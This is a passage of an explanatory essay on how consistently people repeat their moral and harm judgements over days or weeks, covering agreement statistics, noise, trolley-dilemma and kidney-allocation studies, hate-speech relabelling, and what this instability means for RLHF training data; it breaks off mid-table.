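# How stable people's judgements of harm are over time, and what follows for the safety training of AI models

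## How repeated judgements are compared

A harm judgement is a person's verdict or rating of how harmful, wrong or acceptable something is, such as an act, a social media post or a request to a chatbot. People do not always give the same answer when they judge the same thing twice, even a week apart. Test-retest stability is how closely the two answers match.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, one person's death would save five others, and participants rated whether the agent should go ahead, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). In the "Gas" dilemma, one participant in five switched sides of the midpoint. Their ratings moved 3.39 points on average, enough to take someone from 2 to above 5.

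People's ratings of AI replies can also change from one occasion to another. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that one rater scored the same neutral chatbot reply, to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model, 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. This matters to developers of safety-tuned models because they use human harm judgements both to train their models and to test them. *PluriHarms* (2026), for instance, is a test set built from people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. If those ratings vary from day to day, the standard for whether a model passes or fails depends on when they were collected.

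### From a rating to a trained model

Developers usually use human judgements to train a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters pick the better or less harmful of two replies to the same prompt, or they score a single reply. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each reply a number, and they adjust the language model so that its replies get higher numbers. Raters see only a small sample of what the language model writes, so the reward model scores the rest. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparative judgements take the place of a list of correct replies, which nobody has.

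The Bradley-Terry model is the standard formula for turning choices into scores. If the reward model gives reply A the score a and reply B the score b, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1.1 points for A means about a 75% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the labels. The basic Bradley-Terry model does not account for who gave a label or when, so two raters who disagree about a pair have exactly the same effect on the scores as one rater who picks A on Tuesday and B on Friday.

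Most datasets could not reveal the second case, because each rater judged each item only once. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, 56 of which measured whether raters agreed with themselves. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with an imaginary doctor who says in a survey one day that medical resources should go equally to all hospitals, and the next day that they should go wherever they treat the most patients. A survey run on only one of those days would record the doctor's answer as a firm view.

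### Agreement, kappa and correlation

Within-person agreement (also called "intra-rater" or "intra-annotator" agreement) is the share of repeated items on which one person gives the same answer both times. Between-person agreement (also called "inter-rater" agreement) is the share of items on which different people give the same answer. Annotation teams nearly always report only agreement between people, which can make differences in outlook seem larger than they are. In the experiment in *Consistency is Key*, sixteen American crowdworkers labelled short texts as offensive or not, then labelled them again two weeks later. The texts had divided earlier raters. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 68.3% of the time and with themselves 74.4% of the time, so most of the disagreement between people is no more than one person would show when asked twice.

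Percentages like these are easy to read, but they depend heavily on how common each label is. Suppose a rater sorts 100 requests into safe and harmful, and sorts them again a week later. Both times she calls 90 of them safe, and on 90 of the 100 she repeats her first answer. The counts must then be these:

| | Second time: safe | Second time: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First time: safe | 85 | 5 |
| First time: harmful | 5 | 5 |

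Someone who calls nearly everything safe will match herself often whatever she thinks of the individual items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if her second set of labels were unrelated to her first. Both labels would be "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and "harmful" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is much lower than the 90% raw agreement because, as the table shows, she called only five of the first ten "harmful" requests harmful again. Those ten requests matter most to a developer teaching a model what to refuse, and the 90% figure alone doesn't show how inconsistently she labelled them.

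Kappa can mislead in the other direction. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), from a labelling project in Myanmar, describes two annotators who label the same 100 posts. One marks a single post as hate speech and the other marks none, so they agree on 99 posts but their kappa is 0. The project tracked its annotators' progress by plain percentages instead. A rater who calls half the items harmful and repeats 90% of her answers has a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.44 for the rater in the table. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between datasets with very different shares of harmful items. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which reviews 132 publications on annotation quality, points out that no such index has a settled pass mark.

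Some studies repeat an item many times and need another measure. Boerstler and colleagues held up to ten sessions in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. For each repeated pair, they calculated the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often. They call this share response stability, and it runs from 50% to 100%. It gives a higher number than ordinary within-person agreement for the same behaviour. For example, somebody who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%, but only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of her answers match, which is 64%.

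In a follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, the same group (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) also examined the patterns behind individual answers. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's 60 choices and used a formula much like kappa to compare the models' predictions. This kind of comparison can detect that a person has started to weigh a patient's drinking more heavily, for example, even if they gave the same answer to every repeated pair.

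The common measure for ratings on a scale is the test-retest correlation, which is 1 when the second set of ratings rises with the first in a perfect straight line and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Psychometricians often treat anything above 0.70 as adequate, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong stress that this is only a convention. In their data, the "Footbridge" dilemma had a correlation of 0.72, yet 48% of participants changed their rating and 10% switched to the opposite verdict (a reversal). The correlation also stays at 1 if the only change is that every rater becomes ten points harsher between sittings, a shift that would matter a great deal to a platform that removes posts above a fixed score.

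Another option is to count two ratings as a match if they are close. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. This is a good result, but the annotators were not judging harm, and two ratings picked at random from a five-point scale would fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

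### True scores and error

Behind the test-retest correlation stands classical test theory, the traditional account of measurement in psychology. It splits every answer in two:

observed score = true score + error

"True" does not mean morally correct here. A person's true score for an item is the average she would give over endlessly many independent sittings, and the error is whatever pushes a particular answer above or below that average. The theory takes errors to average out at zero, and to have no connection with the true score or with the error at another sitting. It then defines reliability as a ratio:

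reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

If the errors are equally large at both sittings, the correlation between the sittings equals this ratio. That is the reason for calculating it.

Reliability depends on both the rater and the set of items. Suppose a rater's true scores for a batch of requests have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and her errors have a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so her reliability is 400/500, or 0.80. If she rates only borderline requests, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10, her reliability falls to 100/200, or 0.50, even though her errors are no larger. A dataset of deliberately difficult cases will therefore tend to have low reliability even when raters are careful.

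These calculations assume that the true score stays fixed between the two sittings. If a rater reconsiders a case and changes her mind, the change is counted as error, and a retest figure alone cannot show why her answers changed. RLHF relies on a similar assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues list stable attitudes among the conditions under which disagreement between raters is mostly random error and averaging recovers what people think. Keswani and colleagues object that AI alignment research treats moral preferences as fixed when they often change.

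Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. A rater who always takes "harmful" to mean "rude" would have excellent test-retest stability but would be measuring rudeness instead of harm.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Classical test theory puts everything that disturbs an answer into one error term. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, offer a finer division. Their starting point is professionals who ought to be interchangeable, such as two judges in one courthouse, and they call the unwanted variation in such people's verdicts on identical cases system noise. Part of it is level noise: some judges are harsher than others on average. The rest is pattern noise, which comes from the way a particular judge responds to particular cases. A judge may be severe in general and still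 go easy on white-collar defendants. The parts add up as squares, in the form that *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives for cancer doctors:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise of 6 points and pattern noise of 8 points thus make system noise of 10 points, not 14.

Occasion noise, a part of pattern noise, is the variation in one person's judgements of the same case that depends on when they judged it or what state they were in. Tiredness and time pressure are the obvious causes. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Kahneman adds the weather, saying that it is worse to be a defendant on a hot day.

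Harm ratings contain level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. If Ana rates posts ten points harsher than Ben on average, that is level noise. If she is always especially hard on jokes about drugs, that is stable pattern noise. If on Thursday, after a long shift, she gives 70 to a post that she gave 45 on Monday, that is occasion noise. Comparing Ana's ratings with her own earlier ones cancels out her general harshness and her dislike of drug jokes, which are the same on both days, and leaves occasion noise plus any real change of mind. Comparing her ratings with Ben's mixes all of these together. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, applied the framework to the labels behind AI tests. They had at most one label per person per question, so they could not isolate occasion noise and left it in the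 remainder.

The word "unwanted" matters in the definition. Sibony's example in the interview is a diagnosis, where if two doctors disagree, at least one of them is wrong. It is less obvious that at least one of Ana's two judgements, 45 and 70, must be wrong.

### How long to wait

If the second sitting comes too soon, people remember their first answers and repeat them. In classical test theory, memory correlates the errors from the two sittings, which makes the correlation between the judgements too high. A retest within the same hour also misses most occasion noise, since the rater is in much the same mood both times. People may change their minds if the gap is too long, and the correlation is then too low because real changes of opinion are counted as error.

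Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait before asking people to judge the same items again. Of the 56 papers that *Consistency is Key* found, 15 did not give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items within a single session. The longest intervals were a year. Two teams varied the interval, one between a few minutes and a few days and the other between a week and a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. Either fading memory of the first answers or changing views would produce such a fall. Intervals of one or two weeks, like those used by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong and in *Consistency is Key* itself, are a compromise between the risk that people remember their first answers and the risk that their views change.

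Researchers can also make the repeats harder to recognise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the characters in their dilemmas new names in the second week. Boerstler and colleagues hid six repeated pairs of patients among 60 per session, swapped the patients between left and right, and shuffled the order of the details. But if the order of the details affects which patient people choose, shuffling them will change some answers, and researchers will count those changes as instability over time. In long runs of repeated items, raters also get careless and distracted, and relax their standards as they tire, according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), which takes the point from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff.

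## Moral choices repeated after days or weeks

People expect moral judgements to last longer than tastes do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticises a diner for wanting pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral today and acceptable tomorrow is expected to have a reason. This expectation has some support. According to *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020), people tend to hold on to an attitude under direct challenge when they see it as a moral one. But that doesn't show whether they would give the same answer a week later if nobody had argued with them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong knew of only one earlier study that had directly measured the stability of moral judgements.

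### Six dilemmas, three sittings

The 461 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned a dollar per sitting. In the dilemma "Shark", a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. In "Gas", a woman can push a switch that diverts poisonous gas from five workers to one. "Footbridge" involves pushing a large man in front of a runaway railway car, and in "Transplant" a surgeon can kill one patient to get organs for five others. In "Expedition", a hostage can free most of the group by cutting a fellow hostage's throat, and in "Baby" a mother can smother her crying child to keep soldiers from finding the people in the cellar.

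Dropouts and failed attention checks left 288 people with two sittings, and 241 of them also completed a third, six to eight days after the second. These are the changes between the first two sittings:

| Dilemma | Test-retest correlation | Ratings that moved | Reversals | Average size of a reversal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 3.43 |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 3.39 |
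| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 3.40 |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 4.55 |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 3.22 |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 3.35 |
| All six | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 3.56 |

Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, in addition to the 14% that reversed. The other changes, about half of the total, were only in degree.

"Transplant" has the fewest moves and the fewest reversals, yet its correlation is among the lowest. This is probably because most people rate the surgeon who kills similarly, so a few large reversals are enough to lower the correlation.

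The reversals were spread across many participants. Of the participants, 46% reversed on no dilemma, 33% on one and 21% on two or more. If everyone had had the same 14% chance of reversing on every dilemma, the figures would have been about 40%, 40% and 20%. So nearly everyone seems to be somewhat unstable, with reversals slightly more concentrated in some people than equal chances would predict.

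Between the second and third sittings, the correlation rose to 0.74, while 43% of ratings changed and 12% reversed. The loss of less steady participants explains hardly any of this improvement. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis on the same data, Rehren (2020) recalculated the figures for the first interval using only the 241 people who stayed to the end, and got a correlation of 0.67 and 14% reversals. The same check isn't possible for people who left before the second sitting, who made up most of the dropouts. Participants may have been settling into their answers or beginning to remember them.

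People also don't seem to have changed their ratings because they felt surer the second time, which should have moved the ratings towards the ends of the scale. Among ratings that stayed on one side of the midpoint, 45% of the changes went in that direction, which is about what chance would produce.

### Did people change their minds for reasons?

It is reasonable for people to change their answer if they have thought of a good argument in the meantime. In the third session, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether most changes happen this way, an idea they call the reasons hypothesis.

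If people were changing their minds for reasons, reflective and open-minded people should have changed more often. Participants completed a ten-item scale of open-minded thinking, a five-item scale of how much they enjoy hard thinking, and a test of trick sums, such as the one about a bat that costs a dollar more than the ball. None of these scores predicted whether a rating would move. Two predicted reversals, though weakly and in opposite directions. I would not make much of these results, because the scale for enjoying hard thinking had poor internal consistency (0.47, compared with 0.73 in earlier work), and open-minded people who had already thought hard about such cases would have had less reason to change.

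The participants' own reports are more informative. Nearly half (46.5%) said that they had thought about the dilemmas outside the study or discussed them with someone, and 16.2% said that they had changed their minds as a result. Those who reported a change of mind made 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two sittings and 18.8% of the reversals, so they changed their answers about as often as everybody else. People are often wrong about how they reach their judgements, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, but widespread reconsideration should have had a clearer effect on these figures.

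Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's last argument is that people who change a verdict for a reason should stick to the new one. But the odds that a rating would change between the second and third sittings were 3.1 times as high if it had already changed between the first and second, and 4.9 times as high for reversals. They conclude that the changes generally did not last.

That conclusion needs care, because both comparisons use the second sitting. Suppose 1,000 people have a settled verdict on a dilemma and never reconsider it. At each sitting, 10% of their answers come out wrong by accident. The expected counts are:

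| | Changed between second and third sittings | Same at second and third sittings |
|---|---|---|
| Changed between first and second sittings | 90 | 90 |
| Same at first and second sittings | 90 | 730 |

In the example, half of the people who change their answer between the first and second sittings change it again at the third, compared with 11% of the others, so their odds of changing are about eight times as high. Yet nobody has changed their mind, and nobody is more changeable than anyone else. The gap arises because someone who slips only at the second sitting counts as a changer twice, once when their answer changes and again when it changes back.

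Lasting changes of mind would push the odds the other way, so the published result does count against the idea that nearly all the changes were lasting. It leaves room for quite a few, however. Add 60 people to the example who change their minds for good between the first two sittings, and 60 more who do so between the second and third. A quarter of the changes in each interval are now lasting, and an early change still makes the odds of a later one 2.9 times as high. The ratio falls to 1 only when lasting changes make up nearly half of the total. (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's model also adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas, so their ratios are not directly comparable with these.)

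The direction of the changes is more informative. If the changes are purely error, the change between the first two sittings is e₂ − e₁ and the next is e₃ − e₂, where e is the error at each sitting. The second sitting's error enters the two changes with opposite signs, so people tend to move back towards their first answer. If the errors are independent and equally large, the slope relating the second change to the first is −0.5. If all the changes were lasting and unrelated, it would be 0. In the thesis, Rehren had calculated a slope of −0.39, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to −0.34.

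On these assumptions, the temporary share of the variance in people's changes is twice the slope, or 78%, which leaves about a fifth for changes that lasted. The reasons hypothesis therefore fails to explain most of the instability. Reasons could explain some or all of the remaining fifth, but so could a mood or a run of bad nights that lasted from the second week into the third. The calculation cannot distinguish slips around a settled view from answers that people make up afresh each time, because both would average out.

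### Averages and general statements

The earlier study that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong knew of suggests that moral judgements are much more stable. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues asked 122 adults to say yes or no to five sacrifices in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants' average answers in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.66. In two further studies, 130 and 327 people made 32 judgements each across eight contexts known to affect such answers. People kept their standing relative to one another, and Helzer and colleagues describe the aggregated decisions as almost perfectly consistent.

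Both findings can be true, because averaging removes much of the error. Suppose ratings of a dilemma vary because some people are generally more willing to sacrifice one person for several (a variance of 1.5), because people differ in their settled views about that dilemma (1.0), and because of error (1.25). The retest correlation for this dilemma is 2.5 / 3.75, or 0.67. In an average over six such dilemmas, the variance from general willingness stays at 1.5, while the other two variances shrink to a sixth. The retest correlation for the average is then about 1.67 / 1.88, or 0.89, although the individual answers are no more stable than before.

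A participant's average can stay the same even if all her verdicts change. Suppose she approves of the sacrifice only in "Shark", "Gas" and "Baby" one week, and only in the other three dilemmas the next. Her score would be perfectly consistent for a psychologist who wants to know how utilitarian she is, but her verdicts would be useless to a developer who collects one per item.

This also affects how the two studies compare. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that their 0.66 replicates the earlier 0.66, but theirs is the average of six correlations, each for a single dilemma, whereas Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five dilemmas. Single verdicts were therefore probably less stable in the earlier study than in the later one, which isn't surprising, since people could only answer "yes" or "no".

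Luke and Gawronski's longitudinal work also pools each person's answers to a set of dilemmas. Their model uses these answers to estimate how sensitive the person is to consequences and to moral norms, and how strongly the person prefers inaction in general. These estimates can stay stable even if the person's answers to individual dilemmas change.

A natural suspicion is that sacrificial dilemmas are unusually unstable because their inventors built them to be difficult. Rehren compared them with general moral statements from two questionnaires. The better known is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people say how strongly they agree with statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One of its harm statements is about hurting a defenceless animal. Graham and colleagues, Curry and colleagues, and Hatemi and colleagues had each given this questionnaire to the same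 people more than once. Their results for harm look like this beside the dilemmas:

| What people judged | People | Gap | Correlation | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, first to second sitting | 241 | 6–8 days | 0.67 | 14% |
| Dilemmas, second to third sitting | 241 | 6–8 days | 0.74 | 12% |
| Harm statements (Graham and colleagues) | 123 | 37 days | 0.71 | – |
| Harm statements (Curry and colleagues) | 137 | 30 days | 0.51 | – |
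| Harm statements (Hatemi and colleagues), first to second sitting | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.69 | 13% |
| Harm statements (Hatemi and colleagues), second to third sitting | 127 | 1 year | 0.81 | 10% |

Rehren concludes that verdicts on dilemmas are about as stable as other moral judgements. I think the table suggests instead that people's agreement with general statements about harm is more stable. That agreement was as stable over two and a half years as verdicts on dilemmas were over a week. If stability falls as the gap between tests grows, agreement with the general statements would be much more stable than the verdicts at equal gaps. The Curry figure is evidence against this, and the questionnaires use different scales, so the question is far from settled. Still, a difference would make sense, because agreeing that cruelty is bad doesn't require the kind of trade-off that a dilemma is built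 around.

People's answers about harm are not especially stable either. Of the five foundations, purity had the most stable answers in both one-month retests, at 0.82 and 0.75.

### The same case in different words

Retests keep the wording the same, or nearly so, whereas researchers who study framing effects change it, usually by giving different versions of a case to different groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this design cannot give an accurate estimate of the effects' size. If 60% of one group approve of an act and 50% of the other do, perhaps 10% of people are sensitive to the wording, or perhaps 30% would switch in one direction and 20% in the other. They therefore tested four kinds of framing on the same people, and report that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

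People's judgements depend on the form of the question as well as its wording. Landy (2023) tested 134 undergraduates in the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart. The students compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. In one session they chose between the acts or rated them, and in the other they did a matching task, in which people typically fill in a missing number that would make two options equal. The direct killing came out as the better act about 53% of the time with choices and ratings, and 86% with matching. The published version, *Moral preference reversals*, covers six studies with 719 people and reports reversals both between groups and within the same person.

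If a retest had switched from ratings to matching, this would have looked like massive instability, although the method of asking caused it. Expertise does not seem to protect people from such effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that philosophers with high expertise on the issues in question were no less affected by order and framing.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

In sacrificial dilemmas, people decide whether to act or do nothing. Boerstler and colleagues instead chose kidney allocation, to match preference data for AI systems, which usually consists of choices between two options. Their two studies were small. After dropping everyone who had answered fewer than half of the 600 questions, they kept 19 of 30 recruits in the first and 52 of 82 in the second.

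In the larger study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, with more than 99% of answers going to the same patient. Individuals were 99.0% to 99.6% stable on these. The other three pairs divided people, and average stability on them was between 85.8% and 87.9%. Individuals ranged from 50%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

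How close the choice was for each participant mattered more than the number of details to compare. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to factors such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, then calculated a priority score for each patient. On the difficult pairs, the further apart the two scores were, the more stable the answers (a correlation of 0.43). The number of details does not explain the gap between the easy and difficult pairs, because the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on five features, just like the patients in all three difficult pairs.

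They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice, over every possible pair of patients. With random forests, a flexible type of model, the average was 79.6%. To estimate how much of the disagreement came from having so few choices to fit, they invented a decision-maker who always gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties in favour of whoever has more elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. Models fitted to this decision-maker's choices made the same prediction only 88.6% of the time. So about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement could appear without any change of mind, although real people's rules may be easier or harder to learn than this one.

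Models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, and Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that this is only six points lower than the agreement between models of the same person. But they fitted the models of different people to all of a participant's sessions, which could mean 600 choices, and the models of the same person to single sessions of 60. Models fitted to more data are less noisy, so the gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others is probably wider than six points.

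### Do people take hypothetical cases seriously?

Bauman and colleagues have argued that participants often do not take psychologists' moral tasks seriously enough to engage with them as they would in real life. If so, the instability may come from the questionnaire, and people's real moral judgements may be quite steady. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that this is possible and want more research outside the online laboratory. But they reply that the error would still matter, and that how much is tolerable depends on the use. Some researchers, for example, use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, and about one participant in seven would be classified differently a week later.

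I think the kidney data are better evidence against the objection that participants did not care. People who did not care would have been careless about the easy pairs too, but on those pairs participants gave their less usual answer only about 0.7% of the time. Random clicking would produce that answer half the time, so it can account for little more than 1% of responses. On the difficult pairs, participants gave their less usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. They were not rushing either, since these answers took longer on average than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, for example). They also had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

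Both kidney studies used members of the public with nothing at stake, so they don't show that a transplant surgeon would waver as much. But crowdworkers who label posts or chatbot replies are in much the same position as those participants, so this limitation matters less for AI training data than for moral psychology.

### The larger kidney study

Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with sessions about 45 hours apart on average. The format was much the same, with six repeated pairs that each appeared twice per session, but patients now had eight features. In the two simplest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two other pairs, two features favoured each patient. One of these, listed in the paper's appendix, compares a patient of normal weight who has three children, drinks once a day and has committed two serious crimes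 with an obese patient who has no children, doesn't drink and has no criminal record. In the last two pairs, four features favoured each patient.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and much less often on the two simplest pairs. As in the smaller studies, the chance that any two of a person's answers to the same pair will differ is higher than these rates.

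The measure overstates the stability of the least stable people. Participants with three sessions saw each repeated pair six times, and if someone tossed a coin every time, their "usual" answer would still account for about 66% of the total on average. The measure also pools repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so it can't separate instability that built up over days from instability within a single 22-minute session.

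Answers were less stable when the participant found the pair more difficult, took longer, or weighed more features. Part of the link with difficulty may be circular. Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty by the gap between the two patients' priority scores, which they calculated with weights estimated from the participant's other choices. Inconsistent choices produce small weights and therefore small gaps, so every pair looks difficult for an inconsistent participant. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. They still found the link, so I expect it is real.

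Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median twice, once by the stability of their answers and once by the stability of the models fitted to their sessions:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few features and leaned more and more on the most important one |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified |
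| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Went on weighing many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Weighed many features, shifted the weights, and decided faster than the group above |

The groups suggest that people's choices are unstable in different ways. The people who simplified may have been tired, or they may have been working out what they cared about. The choices alone cannot show which, but interviews help a little. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people talked through their kidney decisions. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of their judgements.

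I would treat the groups as rough descriptions, not as types of people. A median split labels half of the participants unstable however stable they all are, and it puts people with nearly identical scores near the median into different groups. The formula for a person's overall model stability adds up the agreement between successive sessions instead of averaging it, so as written it tends to give higher scores to people who attended more sessions. The measure of shifting weights is also a running total that can only go up, which partly explains the strong correlation with time (0.74) that Keswani and colleagues report for the last group.

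The models were also fitted to 60 choices per session, with more features to estimate than in the earlier study. Keswani and colleagues correct their measure of model stability for chance agreement, but not for the fitting error seen with the invented decision-maker. Agreement between a person's models did decline as the gap between sessions grew, which fitting error alone would not cause, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

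Dropout is a bigger worry here than in the dilemma study. Of 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. People who stayed for hours of kidney decisions are probably more conscientious than those who left, so the general public's choices may well be less stable than these figures indicate. But those who stayed had made hundreds of similar choices by the end, and boredom could have made their choices less stable than if they had been asked only twice.

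### How well models predict unstable people

Keswani and colleagues then trained three kinds of AI model on the choices. Two were small neural networks fitted separately to each participant, and one of these used the Bradley-Terry formula. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on half of everyone's choices pooled together. They tested all three on choices held back from training.

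The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for people in the least stable group than for people in the most stable group. For the pooled GPT-2 model the difference was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal models in all four groups.

Some of this gap is unavoidable. If a person picks the same patient from a pair 80% of the time, no model can predict her answers to that pair with more than 80% accuracy in the long run. The grouping also adds to the gap. Keswani and colleagues put people in the least stable group partly because models fitted to their sessions disagreed with each other, so we would expect similar models to predict those people poorly. The result still matters in practice, because unstable people's labels go into training data along with everyone else's, and a model trained on those labels fits unstable people worse.

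A model can also go out of date. Keswani and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry networks on one session at a time and tested them on later sessions. For the least stable group, errors increased modestly with the number of choices since training in three cases out of four. According to the regression in their appendix, a model trained on the first session would get about 27% of this group's choices wrong early in the second session and about 31% by the end of the fifth. For the most stable group, errors would rise from about 15% to 17%.

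## Offensive and hateful posts labelled twice by the same person

Labelling posts as hateful or offensive is much closer to AI training work than choosing between kidney patients, and annotators often disagree about the labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators split on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. On 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they chose only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so they all objected to the post but disagreed about how bad it was. This could mean that people draw the line in different places, which is the paper's interpretation, or that each annotator is unsure where the line falls. One round of labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

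*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that having the same person label a post twice is especially useful for subjective questions, because we can expect annotators to agree with themselves even where we don't expect them to agree with others. The researchers knew of no earlier hate speech project that had checked whether annotators agreed with themselves.

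### Hate speech in two languages

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 comments as hateful or not, and to label them again two to eight weeks later. Half the comments were in English and half in German. The instructions defined hateful language as language that threatens or demeans people because of some part of their identity, such as gender or ethnicity. Annotators got one example of each label and little other guidance, because the researchers wanted the annotators' own views. The results cover the 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check.

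These annotators repeated their first label 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). Pairs of different annotators agreed on a comment's label 64.2% of the time (kappa 0.29).

The second time, annotators saw half of the comments in the other language. Abercrombie and colleagues expected this to lower agreement, because earlier research had found that people take different moral positions in a second language and feel swearwords less strongly. But annotators repeated 76.9% of their labels when the language changed and 72.3% when it stayed the same. Eight of the 22 annotators went against this trend, and the researchers suspect that 96 comments are too few to isolate an effect of language. Still, the result suggests that annotators didn't rely much on remembering the exact wording, which should have helped them more when the language stayed the same.

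Individual annotators repeated between 20.0% and 91.6% of their labels. Someone clicking at random would repeat about half, so the annotator with the lowest figure must have reversed most of her labels in some systematic way. She is unlikely to have mixed up the two answers, because the attention checks were clearly hateful posts and she would have failed them. She may have called nearly everything hateful in one session and very little in the other, or the data may contain a mistake. Without her, the average would be 77.1%.

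The majority verdict of the 22 annotators was steadier than their individual labels. It stayed the same on 88.4% of the comments and changed on about 11 of the 96. The majority matched the dataset's original labels only 71.7% of the time, even though the two people who made those labels had reported almost perfect agreement. Two annotators can evidently agree closely on a standard that a larger group does not share.

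Abercrombie and colleagues looked for features that made a comment's labels unstable, such as length, quotations, offensive words, political terms and names of groups, but none predicted much. Individuals tended to change their labels more on comments that people disagreed about (a correlation of 0.62).

### Does a longer gap make labels less stable?

The two earlier experiments on timing both found that consistency fell as the gap grew, but neither involved judgements of harm. In one, annotators matched the words of a sentence to those of its translation, and in the other they rated the strength of positive or negative feeling.

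For hate speech, Abercrombie and colleagues found no further decline in consistency between two weeks and eight. They take this as support for the view that two weeks is long enough to wait before asking annotators to label the same posts again. The evidence is thin, however. Each of the 22 annotators came back only once, and they differed so much from one another that only a steep decline would have been detectable. Annotators who came back promptly may also have been more careful than those who took two months. In the translation experiment, consistency was still falling between two weeks and a month, so it does not always level off at two weeks.

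### The agreement matrix

Abercrombie also led *Consistency is Key*, whose review found 56 papers. More than half were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. None considered that an annotator's inconsistency might be informative rather than a defect in the labelling.

*Consistency is Key* proposes a way to use that information. If people disagree about an item, they may hold different but steady opinions, or the item may be so unclear that nobody has a steady answer. In the first case each person should repeat her own label. In the second she often won't. Combining within-person and between-person agreement gives four boxes:

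| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **People repeat their own labels** | Subjective: varied but steady views | Straightforward |
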